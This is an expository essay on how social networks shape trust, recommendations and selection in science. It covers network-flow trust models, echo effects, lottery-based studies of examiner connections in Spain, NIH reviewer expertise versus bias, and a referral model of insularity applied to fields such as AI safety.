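Now suppose they both know Uma, whose friendship is worth 3 to Sam and whose friendship with Tess is worth 4 to Uma. Uma promises to pay Tess 3 if the car doesn't come back, and Sam promises to pay Uma the same. Sam would rather pay 3 than lose Uma's friendship, and Uma would rather pass the money on than lose Tess's. Sam can also promise Tess 2 directly, so together the promises cover a car worth 5. Uma values Tess's friendship enough to promise her 4, but she could only collect 3 from Sam, so the weaker of her two friendships limits how much she can promise.

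Tess doesn't have to know Sam. Suppose they are strangers but have a second common friend, whose tie to Sam is worth 2 and to Tess 1. Uma still covers 3 and the second friend covers 1, so Sam can borrow a car worth 4 from Tess.

The full model is a game in five stages:

1. Chance picks a borrower and a lender, and everybody learns what the asset is worth.
2. The borrower publicly proposes who will pay whom if he doesn't return it. If anyone involved refuses, there is no loan.
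3. The borrower uses the asset, then either returns it or sells it for its full value.
4. Everybody sees which he did. If he sold it, each person who promised a payment either makes it in full or loses the friendship with the person who was to receive it.
5. Everybody enjoys the friendships they have left.

Nobody will pay more to save a friendship than it is worth, so a promised payment can't exceed the value of the tie it passes along. Each tie is like a pipe whose capacity is the value of the friendship. The most that could flow from borrower to lender through all the pipes at once is called the maximum flow. It equals the sum, over separate paths between the two people, of the value of the weakest link in each path. Karlan and colleagues define trust between two people as this quantity, and prove that a loan of value *V* is possible exactly when *V* is no greater than the maximum flow.

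Half of the proof is easy. If the flow is large enough, people can promise each other the amounts in the flow, and everyone between borrower and lender breaks even. The other half relies on a 1956 theorem that the maximum flow equals the lowest total value of any set of ties whose removal would separate borrower from lender. If the asset is worth more than that, everyone on the borrower's side of those ties could sell it together, share the money and lose friendships worth less than they gained. In Sam's case, the set with the lowest value is his own two friendships, worth 2 and 3, which gives 5 again.

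The model allows only loans that no such side deal could undermine. Sam might tell Tess that his cousin would be furious if he kept the car. Sam might really fear the cousin's anger, but Tess has no way to punish the cousin, who could forgive Sam in return for half the money.

This point about side deals is probably the most useful part of the model for judging endorsements. Six members of a laboratory might all tell a grantmaker that their colleague is superb. However much they value one another's good opinion, if the laboratory's only tie to the grantmaker is one member's slight acquaintance with her, that acquaintance is all they would lose by misleading her. (They may also be repeating a single opinion, which is a separate problem.) Closure protects a decision-maker only if she is inside the close-knit group or has strong ties to several of its members.

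In an earlier version of the model, by Mobius and Szeidl (2007), uneven ties reduce trust. A path with two links worth 3 each supports a loan of 3, but one with links worth 1 and 5 supports a loan of only 1. A field with a few close friendships and many distant acquaintances may therefore have less trust to draw on than its members think.

Karlan and colleagues tested the model with a survey of 299 households in two poor neighbourhoods of Lima, Peru. Respondents named the people they spent the most time with and those who had lent them money in the past year. They reported 254 loans, averaging about $23. The researchers measured a tie's value by time spent together and found that one more strong path to a possible lender made borrowing from that person 2.7 times as likely. One more medium path made it 1.44 times as likely, and a weak path made no clear difference. Paths through a mutual friend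 had nearly as much effect as direct ones, and a path with one weak link had no more effect than a path that was weak throughout.

The result about weakest links is the most persuasive, because it is hard to explain by kindness between friends alone. Still, a loan may lead people to spend more time together, and Karlan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out other explanations.

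### Dense networks for valuables, loose ones for tips

Coleman thought it an advantage to have friends who know each other, while Burt stressed the value of friends who don't, because they hear different things. Under the model, each appears to have been right about a different kind of exchange. Suppose every tie is worth 1 and Sam has four paths to other people. In a loose network, the paths lead to four different people, each of whom will trust him with something worth 1. In a dense network, they may lead to only two people, who know each other, and each will trust him with something worth 2.

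If Sam mostly wants small favors, such as a tip about a job or a comment on a draft, he does better with four people to ask. If he wants to borrow something valuable, he does better with two who trust him more. More precisely, the choice depends on the profit from borrowing an asset of a given value, multiplied by how often the need arises. A close-knit network is better if this product rises with the asset's value, and a loose one is better if it falls.

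Karlan and colleagues give American universities as an example of a large, informal community that suits the exchange of ideas. But researchers also ask each other for expensive things, such as a year's salary for a stranger, and a small field tends to have high closure whether or not its members want it. Data from 142 American schools showed that, among pupils with the same number of friends, those at smaller schools had friends who were more closely connected to each other, presumably because there were fewer people to choose from.

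### How much a recommender must have to lose

The model also applies to job recommendations, where a weak candidate may reward her friends for praising her. Karlan and colleagues call the reward a bribe, but the term covers favours and being nice to someone, so it also covers endorsements traded within a small field. An employer can believe the friends only if they would lose more by misleading him than the candidate could offer them.

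Suppose, for illustration, that a strong researcher is worth $200,000 to a laboratory and a weak one $50,000, and that one applicant in five is strong. If the laboratory can't tell which applicants are strong, a hire is worth $80,000 on average, which is $120,000 less than a researcher it knows to be strong. If such a researcher can bargain for a quarter of that difference, her pay rises by $30,000. A weak candidate would therefore offer favours worth up to $30,000 for a convincing recommendation.

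One recommender whose relationship with the laboratory's director is worth $20,000 is not enough, because the candidate could more than compensate the recommender for losing it. Two recommenders with separate relationships of that size are enough, since together they would lose $40,000. But two are not enough if they know the director only through the same mutual friend, whose relationship with him is worth $25,000.

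In general, the trust between employer and recommenders must at least equal the candidate's share of the extra value of a strong hire. Strong ties should therefore matter most in skilled work, where the difference between a good and a bad hire is largest. Karlan and colleagues point to a 1967 study of American college professors, who relied more on personal networks to get jobs with higher rank, less teaching and more prestige. That fits the model, but it would also fit favouritism, since people most want to give their friends the attractive jobs.

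### Where the threat fails in research

In the fourth stage of the game, everybody sees whether the borrower returned the car. It is harder to see whether someone who vouched for a researcher was honest, because a project can also fail when the problem is too hard or the researcher is unlucky. If only one bad endorsement in ten comes to light, the two recommenders with $40,000 to lose risk an average of $4,000, and $5,000 in favours would be enough to corrupt them.

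If the decision-maker punished vouchers for every disappointing candidate, whatever the reason, honest vouchers would suffer for bad luck. The sensible ones would then recommend only safe people with conventional plans, which would seriously harm a field that needs new ideas.

Someone who notices a bad endorsement still has to tell others. A junior researcher who complains that a famous professor sent her a hopeless colleague may later have that professor review her grant application. People who argue that networks keep endorsers honest tend to assume that such news spreads on its own, but according to *Reputation on the Line* (2025), a study of trust in high-risk work, we know very little about what motivates third parties to share information.

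The endorser must also have something to lose. In laboratory games that people play repeatedly, trust tends to hold up for most of the game and then collapse in the last few rounds, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Third-Party Effects* (Barrera and Buskens, 2009). A professor about to retire is like a player in those last rounds, unless he cares about his good name for its own sake, as many people do. A young researcher about to leave for another industry may be in the same position.

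At the other extreme, some people are too hard to replace. A Maghribi merchant who broke with a dishonest agent could hire another. A grantmaker who stops consulting one of the only twenty people who understand a subject makes her own job harder, and she may need that person's opinion next week. In the model, a friendship ends automatically when someone breaks a promise, so nobody has to decide whether ending it is worthwhile. Mark Granovetter, a sociologist who helped develop the enforcement argument, also pointed out that the trust such networks create provides opportunities for fraud.

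The threat still has some force when a voucher calls a candidate reliable, since colleagues soon find out whether she is, but it has much less when he praises her ideas.

### Bandwidth and echo

The argument so far has assumed that the news going round a close-knit network is true, which Burt doubts. His *Bandwidth and Echo* distinguishes two hypotheses about how closure affects information. On the bandwidth hypothesis, more connections give people more ways to learn how someone has behaved. On the echo hypothesis, closure adds little information and mostly reinforces what people were already inclined to think.

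Echo can arise from politeness alone. Burt (2012), in *Network Structure of Advantage*, gives the example of someone whose friend has just come out of a bad relationship. She tells stories against the former partner and keeps the nice ones to herself. Much the same can happen when a grantmaker tells a colleague that he wasn't impressed by a candidate's talk. The colleague, who thought the talk dull but the candidate's last paper excellent, mentions only the talk. The grantmaker now believes that two people have independently found the candidate weak. If he repeats this to a third person, that person will probably be polite as well. Burt calls the result "ignorant certainty".

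Burt's evidence includes 46,231 ratings that bankers and analysts at a large financial organisation gave their colleagues over four years. He measured a banker's reputation as the average of the ratings the banker received. The correlation between one year's reputation and the next year's was 0.73 when the people rating a banker had many contacts in common, but only 0.09 when they had none. Good and bad reputations were about equally stable.

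The enforcement argument requires reputations to be fairly stable, since a bad reputation that everyone forgets by next year won't deter anybody. But a reputation may be stable because it is accurate or because the same few people keep repeating it. To tell the difference, Burt looked at whether the mutual contacts themselves liked or disliked the banker. Friends helped more than enemies, but both made good and bad ratings from colleagues more likely, even though one would expect friends to improve a colleague's opinion of the banker and enemies to damage it. This pattern is what one would expect if people mostly bring up whichever stories suit the conversation.

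The best-known evidence for echo comes from an older study, *Kinds of Third-Party Effects on Trust* (1995), in which Burt and Marc Knez analysed a survey of 284 senior managers at a large American technology firm. The managers named their contacts and described how close they were to each one and how close the contacts were to one another. Burt and Knez measured trust by asking the managers with whom they would discuss leaving for a job at another firm, which is risky to mention to the wrong person. They measured distrust by asking which colleague had made it hardest for them to do their job.

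Managers were more likely to trust a close contact if the two shared strong mutual connections. With distant contacts, mutual connections were associated with more distrust. Third parties seemed to make people more certain of the attitude their own relationship had already suggested. In a 2000 review, Burt reports that network closure is as strongly associated with distrust and character assassination as with trust.

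The managers' survey is weaker evidence for echo than it first appears. Accurate gossip would also increase both trust and distrust, since some colleagues deserve trust and others deserve distrust. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it recorded only what managers thought of their colleagues, not how trustworthy those colleagues were. It also collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the gossip or the opinion came first. Still, if closure worked only by making people behave better, it should have reduced distrust.

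Dekker's *Effects of Positions in Knowledge Networks on Trust* tested both ideas on 55 account managers at a financial services firm, measuring trust in colleagues' abilities separately from trust in their intentions. The data strongly supported the gossip argument for both kinds of trust, but support for the idea that closure makes people trustworthy was weak and ambiguous. The study was small and limited to one firm, but it helps that someone other than Burt found the same pattern.

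Barrera and Buskens avoided some of the problems of surveys by controlling what people knew. In their experiment, one player decided how much money to entrust to a partner, the experimenters multiplied it, and the partner decided how much to send back. Some players learned how much another player had sent and how much had come back, while others learned only the amount sent. Players learned mostly from their own experience. When they used information from others, imitation seemed to matter most, so they tended to trust more when others had. A funder who supports a researcher because another funder has done so is imitating in the same way, and may never ask how the first grant turned out.

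### Accuracy or only certainty

Mutual contacts can correct an opinion of someone as well as reinforce it. Opper and Zou (2023), in *Trust in Difficult People*, asked 384 Chinese managers about colleagues who had become difficult after a serious transgression. Managers trusted such a colleague more if they had contacts in common, apparently because the contacts could offer a different view of what had happened. The effect was smaller for managers whose own networks were closed. Opper and Zou suggest that these managers were less used to hearing conflicting interpretations and therefore more rigid about right and wrong.

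Personal experience also reduces people's dependence on gossip. In Burt's financial organisation, colleagues who had just begun working together were more likely to rate each other well if they shared many contacts. By the third year of a relationship, the number of shared contacts made no detectable difference. The Glasgow physicists came to rely on their own experience of their Russian visitor sooner, because they could see his predictions confirmed in the lab.

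Closure therefore seems most likely to make endorsements accurate when someone in the network can check the facts fairly soon and report them with little to fear. A diamond merchant with a magnifying glass can do both, and so can a laboratory head whose new researcher keeps missing deadlines, if she doesn't depend on the person who recommended him. When nobody can check, people still talk, and they may all become very sure of a candidate without learning anything new about her.

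A grantmaker can reduce the echo by asking a colleague's opinion before giving her own, or by calling someone neither of them knows well. Either step may stop her from mistaking her first impression for the field's view.

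## Whether connections inform or distort judgement in science

Even a colleague who gives her opinion first may be partial. A professor on a hiring committee who argues for her former student may be passing on what she knows about his work or doing him a favour, and she may not know which.

The committee's records won't show which explanation is right, because both predict that candidates with a friend on the committee will win more often. The same ambiguity arises in a long-running French debate about universities that hire their own former members. Godechot, Issiakou and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 8,000 appointments of assistant professors in France between 2017 and 2024 in *Academic inbreeding*. They explain that some people regard the practice as clientelism, while others think a candidate who already knows the university will be useful sooner.

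A friend on the committee may also make no difference. Good scientists tend to know a lot of people, so a candidate with twenty excellent papers is more likely to have met someone on the committee. That candidate would probably have got the job from a committee of strangers too.

### How to tell knowledge from partiality

Economists can rule out that last possibility when officials choose the committee by lot. Two candidates may both have former advisers who are eligible to serve, but only one of the advisers is drawn. If candidates whose adviser was drawn do better across thousands of such cases, the adviser's presence must be the reason.

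The lottery shows that a connection helped but not why. To find out why, researchers usually look at how the successful candidates performed later. Suppose a committee promotes everyone whose ability it puts at 70 or above. An adviser who reports honestly will lift some dull-looking candidates over the line and push some impressive-looking ones below it. The connected candidates who get through should then turn out better than the other successful ones. An adviser who simply adds five points to a friend's mark will let in people whom the committee would otherwise have put at 65, and they should turn out worse.

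Bramoullé and Huremović (2017), in *Promotion through Connections*, point out three weaknesses in this test. Publications take years to appear and are an imperfect measure of quality. Promotion may also change how much people publish, and this change may differ for the well connected, who might take on more committee work, for example. Finally, the test shows only whether information or favouritism had the larger effect. If an adviser provides a lot of both, their successful candidates could be just as good as everyone else's, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the connection had little effect.

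### Spain's lottery for professors

In the 1990s, 93% of tenured posts at Spanish universities went to internal candidates. To make the system more meritocratic, the government required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor between 2002 and 2006 to first pass a national exam in their discipline. After applications closed, ministry officials drew the seven examiners at random from the eligible professors.

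Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used this lottery to study the effects of connections. Their 2012 working paper covers 967 exams and almost 32,000 applications, of which about 11% succeeded. They compared candidates who had the same expected number of connections on the committee but ended up with different numbers after the draw.

| Examiner whom the lottery put on the committee | Rise in the candidate's chance of promotion | Later research by those promoted, against other successful candidates |
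|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 9 percentage points (78%) | Weaker |
| Colleague from the same university | 4 points (35%) | Weaker |
| Weak tie | 2 points (19%) | Stronger |

A weak tie here means that the examiner and the candidate had met through a doctoral thesis committee. For instance, the examiner might have sat on the candidate's committee, or the two might have served together on someone else's. The researchers detected no benefit for candidates who only had an adviser or a co-author in common with the examiner.

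Being one standard deviation above the other candidates in each of publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees added about 7 points, and an adviser's presence added slightly more. The candidates whom advisers helped had weaker research records than other successful candidates, both before the exam and in the five years after it. If advisers were using private knowledge of research talent, these candidates should have done better afterwards.

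The advisers might have known about other merits, such as good teaching or a willingness to help colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues think such merits would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole advantage. In a survey of 1,294 eligible examiners, publications in indexed journals were rated the most important factor in promotion. Their argument is reasonable, but respondents may not admit how much they value a pleasant colleague.

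The result for weak ties is less certain, because the later advantage of these candidates was only marginally significant across all the exams. It was much clearer among new associate professors, where one more weak tie on the committee was associated with later research that was a quarter of a standard deviation better. These candidates were early in their careers, so there was more about them that a stranger couldn't look up.

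In the smaller half of the disciplines, candidates could expect 56% more strong ties on their committee, and each strong tie also helped them more. Examiners who were distinguished researchers overrated their connections about as much as other examiners did, so a grantmaker may be wrong to assume that an eminent scientist is free of this bias.

### Reading favours from the decisions themselves

Bramoullé and Huremović reanalysed the Spanish data with a method that doesn't need data on later publications. It assumes that information and favours affect decisions differently. A committee that knows more about a candidate relies less on the published record, so its decisions look more random to an outsider, while a committee doing a favour applies a lower standard.

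In the simplest version of their model, a candidate without connections wins promotion with probability Φ((*x* − *a*)/*s*). Here *x* is the strength of the published record, *a* is the bar, *s* is the spread of everything else the committee can see, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the bar into a probability. For a connected candidate, the probability is Φ((*x* + *B* − *a*)/(*σs*)). Favours add a bonus *B*, and private information multiplies the spread by *σ*, which is greater than 1.

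For example, suppose *s* is 1, one candidate's record is 1 above the bar, and another's is 1 below it. Suppose also that *B* is 0.5 when there are favours and *σ* is 1.5 when there is information.

| | Record above the bar | Record below the bar |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | 84% | 16% |
| Information only | 75% | 25% |
| Favours only | 93% | 31% |
| Both | 84% | 37% |

Information helps the candidate with the weaker record and hurts the one with the stronger record. A candidate who looks excellent on paper already has a good chance, so good news from an insider can't add much, while bad news can do a lot of damage. Favours help both candidates. In the last row, the stronger candidate has an 84% chance with or without the connection, even though the connection both informs and biases the committee, so a simple comparison could easily mislead.

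For candidates to associate professor, Bramoullé and Huremović found strong evidence that both weak and strong ties carried information. They detected no favouritism from weak ties, but favouritism from strong ties outweighed the information. For candidates to full professor, they detected no information and strong favouritism from both kinds of tie. By then everyone could read the candidate's record, so an acquaintance had little information to add.

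Bramoullé and Huremović prove that if favours can vary in any way with a candidate's record, their method cannot separate favours from information using the decisions alone. A committee that gave its biggest favours to the friends with the thinnest records would also seem to be ignoring the record, and so would look well informed. They therefore have to assume some limit on how favours vary. Still, their conclusions agree with what Zinovyeva and Bagues found from later publications, and the two methods could easily have given different results.

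### Lotteries in Paris and Italy

The École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales, a leading social science institution in Paris, also chose at random part of the commission that ranked job applicants before the whole faculty voted. Godechot (2016), in *The chance of influence*, studied appointments from 1960 to 2005 and found that an applicant's odds of making the shortlist doubled when the draw included their doctoral adviser. This confirms, over 45 years and in another country, that advisers have a large effect, but it doesn't show whether they informed the commission or pressured it.

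Connections can also affect who applies. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2019), in *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection*, studied national evaluations in Italy, where researchers could still decide not to apply after learning who was on the committee. They were less likely to apply when the lottery used to choose evaluators had picked a colleague or co-author, apparently because connected researchers had a better idea of their chances and those with little hope of success stayed away. Those who did apply got more favourable evaluations from their connections, but an analysis that ignored the missing applicants would overestimate this advantage by 29%. The Spanish results avoid this problem because applications closed before the draw.

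A friend who says "I wouldn't apply this year" saves everyone time, but an applicant without friends has to find out the hard way.

### Related reviewers at the National Institutes of Health

The studies of advisers and colleagues concern people who know each other, whereas Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) concerns people who work on similar things. Li examined grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

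Such a reviewer is likely to understand the application and to think its subject important, having devoted his career to it. In advice for applicants, one NIH reviewer described how someone in his position thinks: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

NIH applicants usually know who sits on a review panel and can ask for the panel they prefer, so reviewers aren't matched to applicants at random. Li addressed this by using the difference between a panel's permanent members, who serve for four years, and its temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. An applicant cited by two permanent members had more influential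 connections than one cited by two temporary members, but there was no obvious reason why she should be a better scientist.

She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were, which is normally impossible. But applicants for these grants, which averaged $1.7 million, had to show so many preliminary results that much of the work was often nearly finished. They tended to publish it whether or not they got the money. Li matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications with papers the same people published too soon after the review for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the papers' citations.

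In the 2013 draft of the study, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. This increase is small, but it equals the effect of a quarter of a standard deviation in application quality. Related reviewers were also better at recognising quality. Li measured this with a correlation, which was more than 50% higher for applicants related to at least one permanent member.

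To find out which effect mattered more, she calculated what would happen if panels treated related applicants as though they were unrelated. This would remove both the bias and the expertise, and the quality of the funded research would fall by 2% to 3%. For the published version, the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss at around 3%, and Li writes in her abstract only that expertise "weakly" dominates bias. The benefit of the insiders' expertise was therefore only slightly greater than the harm from their bias. This result also depends on citations as a measure of quality, and researchers who favour each other's subject on panels will probably cite each other's papers too.

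The favouritism may depend on reviewers knowing whose work they are reading. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals in a blinded grant competition at a research university. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, presumably because they saw more of the flaws. This is consistent with Li's finding that related reviewers are better informed, but it suggests that familiarity with a subject isn't enough to make a reviewer generous. Hiding names is hardly practical in a field where twenty people can quickly recognise each other's ideas.

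### Why Spain and the NIH came out differently

In Spain strong connections made selection worse, but at the NIH related reviewers made it slightly better. The type of tie is probably the main reason, since citing someone's work creates no obligation to find them a job. Each NIH reviewer also had less power, because a panel has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, whereas an adviser in Spain had one vote in seven.

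Journal editors are a useful comparison because their ties to authors can be close. Bramoullé and Huremović mention a study of top economics and finance journals, in which papers by authors connected to the editors tended to receive more citations than others. Zinovyeva and Bagues cite similar evidence about editors and their department colleagues. An editor who publishes a friend's bad paper damages the journal and perhaps her own reputation, whereas a Spanish examiner who promoted a weak former student to a post at another university lost very little and gained the new professor's gratitude. This difference fits the Kolkata experiment, in which able men recommended able workers only when their own pay depended on it, but nobody has directly tested whether it explains how editors and examiners behave.

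### The friendship bonus in Sweden

The most famous study of connections in science, *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), is better known for its findings about women. Wennerås and Wold studied how the Swedish Medical Research Council scored applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. The scores were secret, so they used Sweden's press freedom laws to obtain them (Aldersley-Williams, 1997, *Too many men in white coats*).

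Wennerås and Wold measured the productivity of 114 applicants, 62 of them men, by publications and citations, then checked what else predicted the reviewers' scores for competence. Women had to be about 2.6 times as productive as men to get the same score. According to The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions*, Wennerås put the advantage of being a man at 20 extra papers in good journals. A tie to someone on the committee added about the same advantage.

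The second result is remarkable because the council already barred reviewers from scoring applicants with whom they had ties. Those applicants still received higher scores, because the supposedly neutral members gave better marks to people connected with their fellow reviewers.

In 2008, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten published a repeat of the analysis using later applications to the Swedish medical research council. In just over a decade, the bias against women had disappeared or even reversed, with women scoring about 10% higher than comparable men. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still got a bonus of about 15%. Sandstrom (2011) notes that both studies used the same definition of a conflict of interest, which relied on what committee members reported and the council's minutes recorded.

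Neither Swedish study had a lottery, and both measured applicants' merit mainly by their publications. Some of the bonus could therefore reflect real knowledge, if the connected reviewer told the others things that the publications didn't show. But knowledge alone doesn't easily explain the neutral reviewers' behaviour, which looks at least partly like politeness towards a colleague who would next be reviewing someone they knew.

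### The Matthew effect

All these studies stop at a single decision or a few years after it. But a researcher who wins a grant or a post lists it in the next application, where other people take it as a sign of merit. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, argued in 1968 that scientists with a reputation get more credit for a given contribution than those without one. He called this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Sociologists call the general process cumulative advantage.

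It is hard to prove that winning one prize helps a researcher win the next, because people who win repeatedly may just be better. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) addresses this by comparing Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early grant with others who narrowly missed it. The grants, called Veni, gave €250,000 to people who had recently finished a doctorate, and the funder awarded them strictly in order of score. Researchers just above the cutoff were probably no better than those just below it, and the two groups had similar publications and citations.

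Their careers then went apart:

- Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant from the same funder, against 10% of the narrow losers.
- Over eight years the winners collected about €180,000 more in later grants, more than twice as much as the losers, without counting the Veni grant itself.
- By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, against 19% of the losers.

The early grant had no visible effect on publications or citations, so the winners don't seem to have used the money to pull ahead scientifically. Part of the explanation is that fewer of the losers applied for the mid-career grant (40%, against 59% of the winners), and this wasn't because they had left academia or moved abroad.

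Discouragement explains only part of the gap in the Dutch figures. Among those who applied, about 44% of the winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, well short of the winners' 26%. Bol and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, or that the winners had more time to write a good proposal.

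In a much larger replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) found less sign that early funding impressed later reviewers. They analysed 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Of the people who had won early funding, 26% won later funding, against 15% of those who hadn't. Among applicants who had been close to the funding line, the gap shrank to 20% against 18%, with roughly a 9% chance that the true difference was in the opposite direction. Most of the raw gap therefore reflected differences between the applicants.

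Traag and colleagues estimated the effect on applicants further from the line with a statistical model, inferring each applicant's quality from citations and review scores. In this model, an average applicant with earlier funding had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for one without it. Reviewers didn't give previously funded people higher scores, and if anything gave them slightly lower ones. The study followed people only within one funder, though, so some who seemed to have given up may have applied elsewhere.

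Together with the Dutch results, this shows that the Matthew effect is real but probably smaller than Bol and colleagues found, and that it depends mostly on who keeps applying. Suppose a friend's recommendation wins a grant for one of two equally good researchers, and the other narrowly misses out. The friend has influenced only one decision, but the unsuccessful researcher is now less likely to apply for the next grant, and nobody will notice her absence. Years later the first researcher has won more grants, so the friend's judgement appears to have been right.

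In an earlier study, researchers who narrowly missed a grant and later applied again had more citations than narrow winners, which suggested that rejection makes researchers better. Traag and colleagues found the same pattern near the funding cutoff but think the apparent benefit is probably an illusion. Rejected people are more likely to reapply if their work has gone well in the meantime, so comparing only those who reapply leaves out the ones who did badly. In Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, Traag recommends that funders tell near misses how close they came and encourage them to try again, which costs almost nothing.

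### What recusal removes

A recusal rule, which requires people to step aside from decisions about candidates they are connected with, works only as well as it is enforced. Spanish law told examiners to withdraw if they had a well-known friendship with a candidate, but of 832 professors assigned by lottery to judge their own former doctoral students, only 22 withdrew. Examiners as a whole dropped out, for any reason, at about the same rate.

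An exclusion rule that people obey can also remove useful knowledge. Li estimates that the NIH would have funded slightly worse research if it had excluded everyone whose work was close to an applicant's. In Spain, excluding examiners with weak ties to candidates would probably have done harm at the associate level, where these examiners seem to have recognised promising people whom strangers overlooked. Excluding advisers, co-authors and close colleagues would also have removed some knowledge, but these examiners did candidates larger favours.

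Zinovyeva and Bagues suggest that the best examiner knows a candidate well enough to be informed about them but not so well as to owe them anything. A sensible rule would therefore exclude strong ties and allow weak ones, and would be stricter for senior candidates, about whom an acquaintance has less to reveal. Li finds that expertise outweighs bias on average, but this doesn't make the bias harmless. She worries that a young scientist from a minority or a rural institution may decide not to enter a field that seems clubby. In Love's *When the experts are biased*, she adds that researchers who expect a panel to be biased against them may put less effort into their work and their applications. Neither loss appears in a calculation based on the applications a funder receives.

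Small fields have fewer judges to choose from. In a hypothetical field, 20 people can judge a candidate's work. Three of them have supervised her, written with her or shared her employer, and another nine know her slightly. Excluding the three leaves 17 judges. Excluding everybody who knows her leaves eight, and perhaps only two of those follow her particular problem closely. A funder for AI alignment could easily find that excluding everybody who knows the candidate leaves nobody competent to ask.

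The committee could instead let an adviser give evidence without a vote. She would describe what she had seen the candidate do, answer questions and leave before the scoring. The committee would still learn most of what she knows and could judge for itself how far to trust her enthusiasm. But she could still influence the scores, as the Swedish reviewers raised those of a colleague's associates even though the colleague wasn't scoring them. The remaining members need to be able to give her candidate a low score, which is hard if she will soon be reviewing their own students.

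## Insularity: how endorsement narrows who gets in

A committee can discount an adviser's enthusiasm for her former student, but it can't consider someone who never heard about the post. The Spanish and Swedish studies compared only people who had applied, so they leave out able people who never did. There may be many of them, especially where employers fill posts by asking their staff whom they know.

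A field is insular when access to it depends on already knowing its members, so that it misses able outsiders. If two people would do a job equally well but only one has friends in the field, a bigger gap between their chances of getting the job means a more insular field.

By this definition, a field can turn nearly everyone away without being insular. An orchestra that auditions violinists behind a screen may reject 99 in 100 of them, but a stranger has the same chance as the conductor's niece. A family firm that hires every cousin who asks is insular but not selective. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. That makes MATS selective, but to tell whether it is insular, we would need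 to know whether applicants who had already met a mentor did better than equally good applicants who hadn't.

People in a field may also know each other well without having kept anybody out. Thirty strangers who spend a winter at an Antarctic research station will have very high closure by spring. Agreement isn't proof of insularity either, since good evidence can persuade people who have never met. Members of an insular group can also disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, found more disagreement within AI safety than an outsider might expect, but all 17 could have found their first job through a friend.

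### Unheard or discredited

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can end up listening only to itself. One is the epistemic bubble, which leaves out relevant voices, often without anyone intending it. People choose friends because they like them, then rely on the same friends for news. "Friends make for good parties, but poor information networks," Nguyen writes. He imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics, who would tell him about every new opera but nothing about rap.

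Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members. Its members regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, and give each other extra credibility. To belong, a person must also accept certain core beliefs, including some that justify this distrust. The echo Burt described among bankers requires much less, only that colleagues be polite.

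The distinction matters because the two need different remedies. Meeting an outsider can be enough to burst a bubble, because someone inside it has no particular reason to dismiss what she says. People in an echo chamber have already heard that outsiders can't be trusted, and contact with them may only confirm the warning. Nguyen adds that a community can be both a bubble and an echo chamber to some degree.

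A laboratory that hears only about its employees' friends is in a bubble, but if a stranger's excellent application arrives, the staff will read it with interest and may well hire her. At a second laboratory, the staff have all come to believe that people from her kind of department don't take the risks of AI seriously. They will read the same application looking for signs of frivolity and will probably find some. Advertising the job would help the first laboratory a good deal but would hardly help the second.

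### A founding circle and its successors

A small model shows how long referrals alone can keep a founding group dominant in a field. Suppose people from one circle, say a few universities and shared houses, hold 90% of the posts in a new field. The field fills 70% of its vacancies by referral, and referrers name someone from their own group 90% of the time. It fills the other 30% through open calls, where 30% of applicants belong to the circle. Everyone is equally able, and open calls favour neither group.

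Of the first 100 people hired, 70 come by referral, 63 through members of the circle and 7 through others. About 57 of the 63 are themselves members, as is about one of the 7. The open call fills the other 30 posts, 9 of them with members. The circle therefore gets about 66 of the 100 posts, although its members make up only 30% of the applicants to an open call.

If each cohort then refers the next, the circle's share follows the rule

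*c*′ = *r*[*hc* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)] + (1 − *r*)*p*

where *c* is its share of the current cohort, *c*′ its share of the next one, *r* the proportion of hires by referral, *h* the chance that people name someone from their own group, and *p* the circle's share of the open pool. With the numbers above, its share of successive cohorts is 66%, 53% and 46%, and eventually settles at about 36%. With open calls only, it would be 30% straight away.

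| Hires made by referral | First cohort | Second cohort | Third cohort | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 30% | 46% | 35% | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 56% | 42% | 37% | 33% |
| 70% | 66% | 53% | 46% | 36% |
| 90% | 77% | 67% | 60% | 43% |
| 100% | 82% | 76% | 70% | 50% |

In the long run, even a field that hires seven people in ten by referral is only six percentage points above the share it would have with open calls. Most of the unfairness comes early. Someone from the circle is 4.6 times as likely to get a post as an equally able outsider in the first cohort, but only about a third more likely in the long run. However, a cohort might take several years to pass, and the early cohorts may go on to run the laboratories and choose the research questions.

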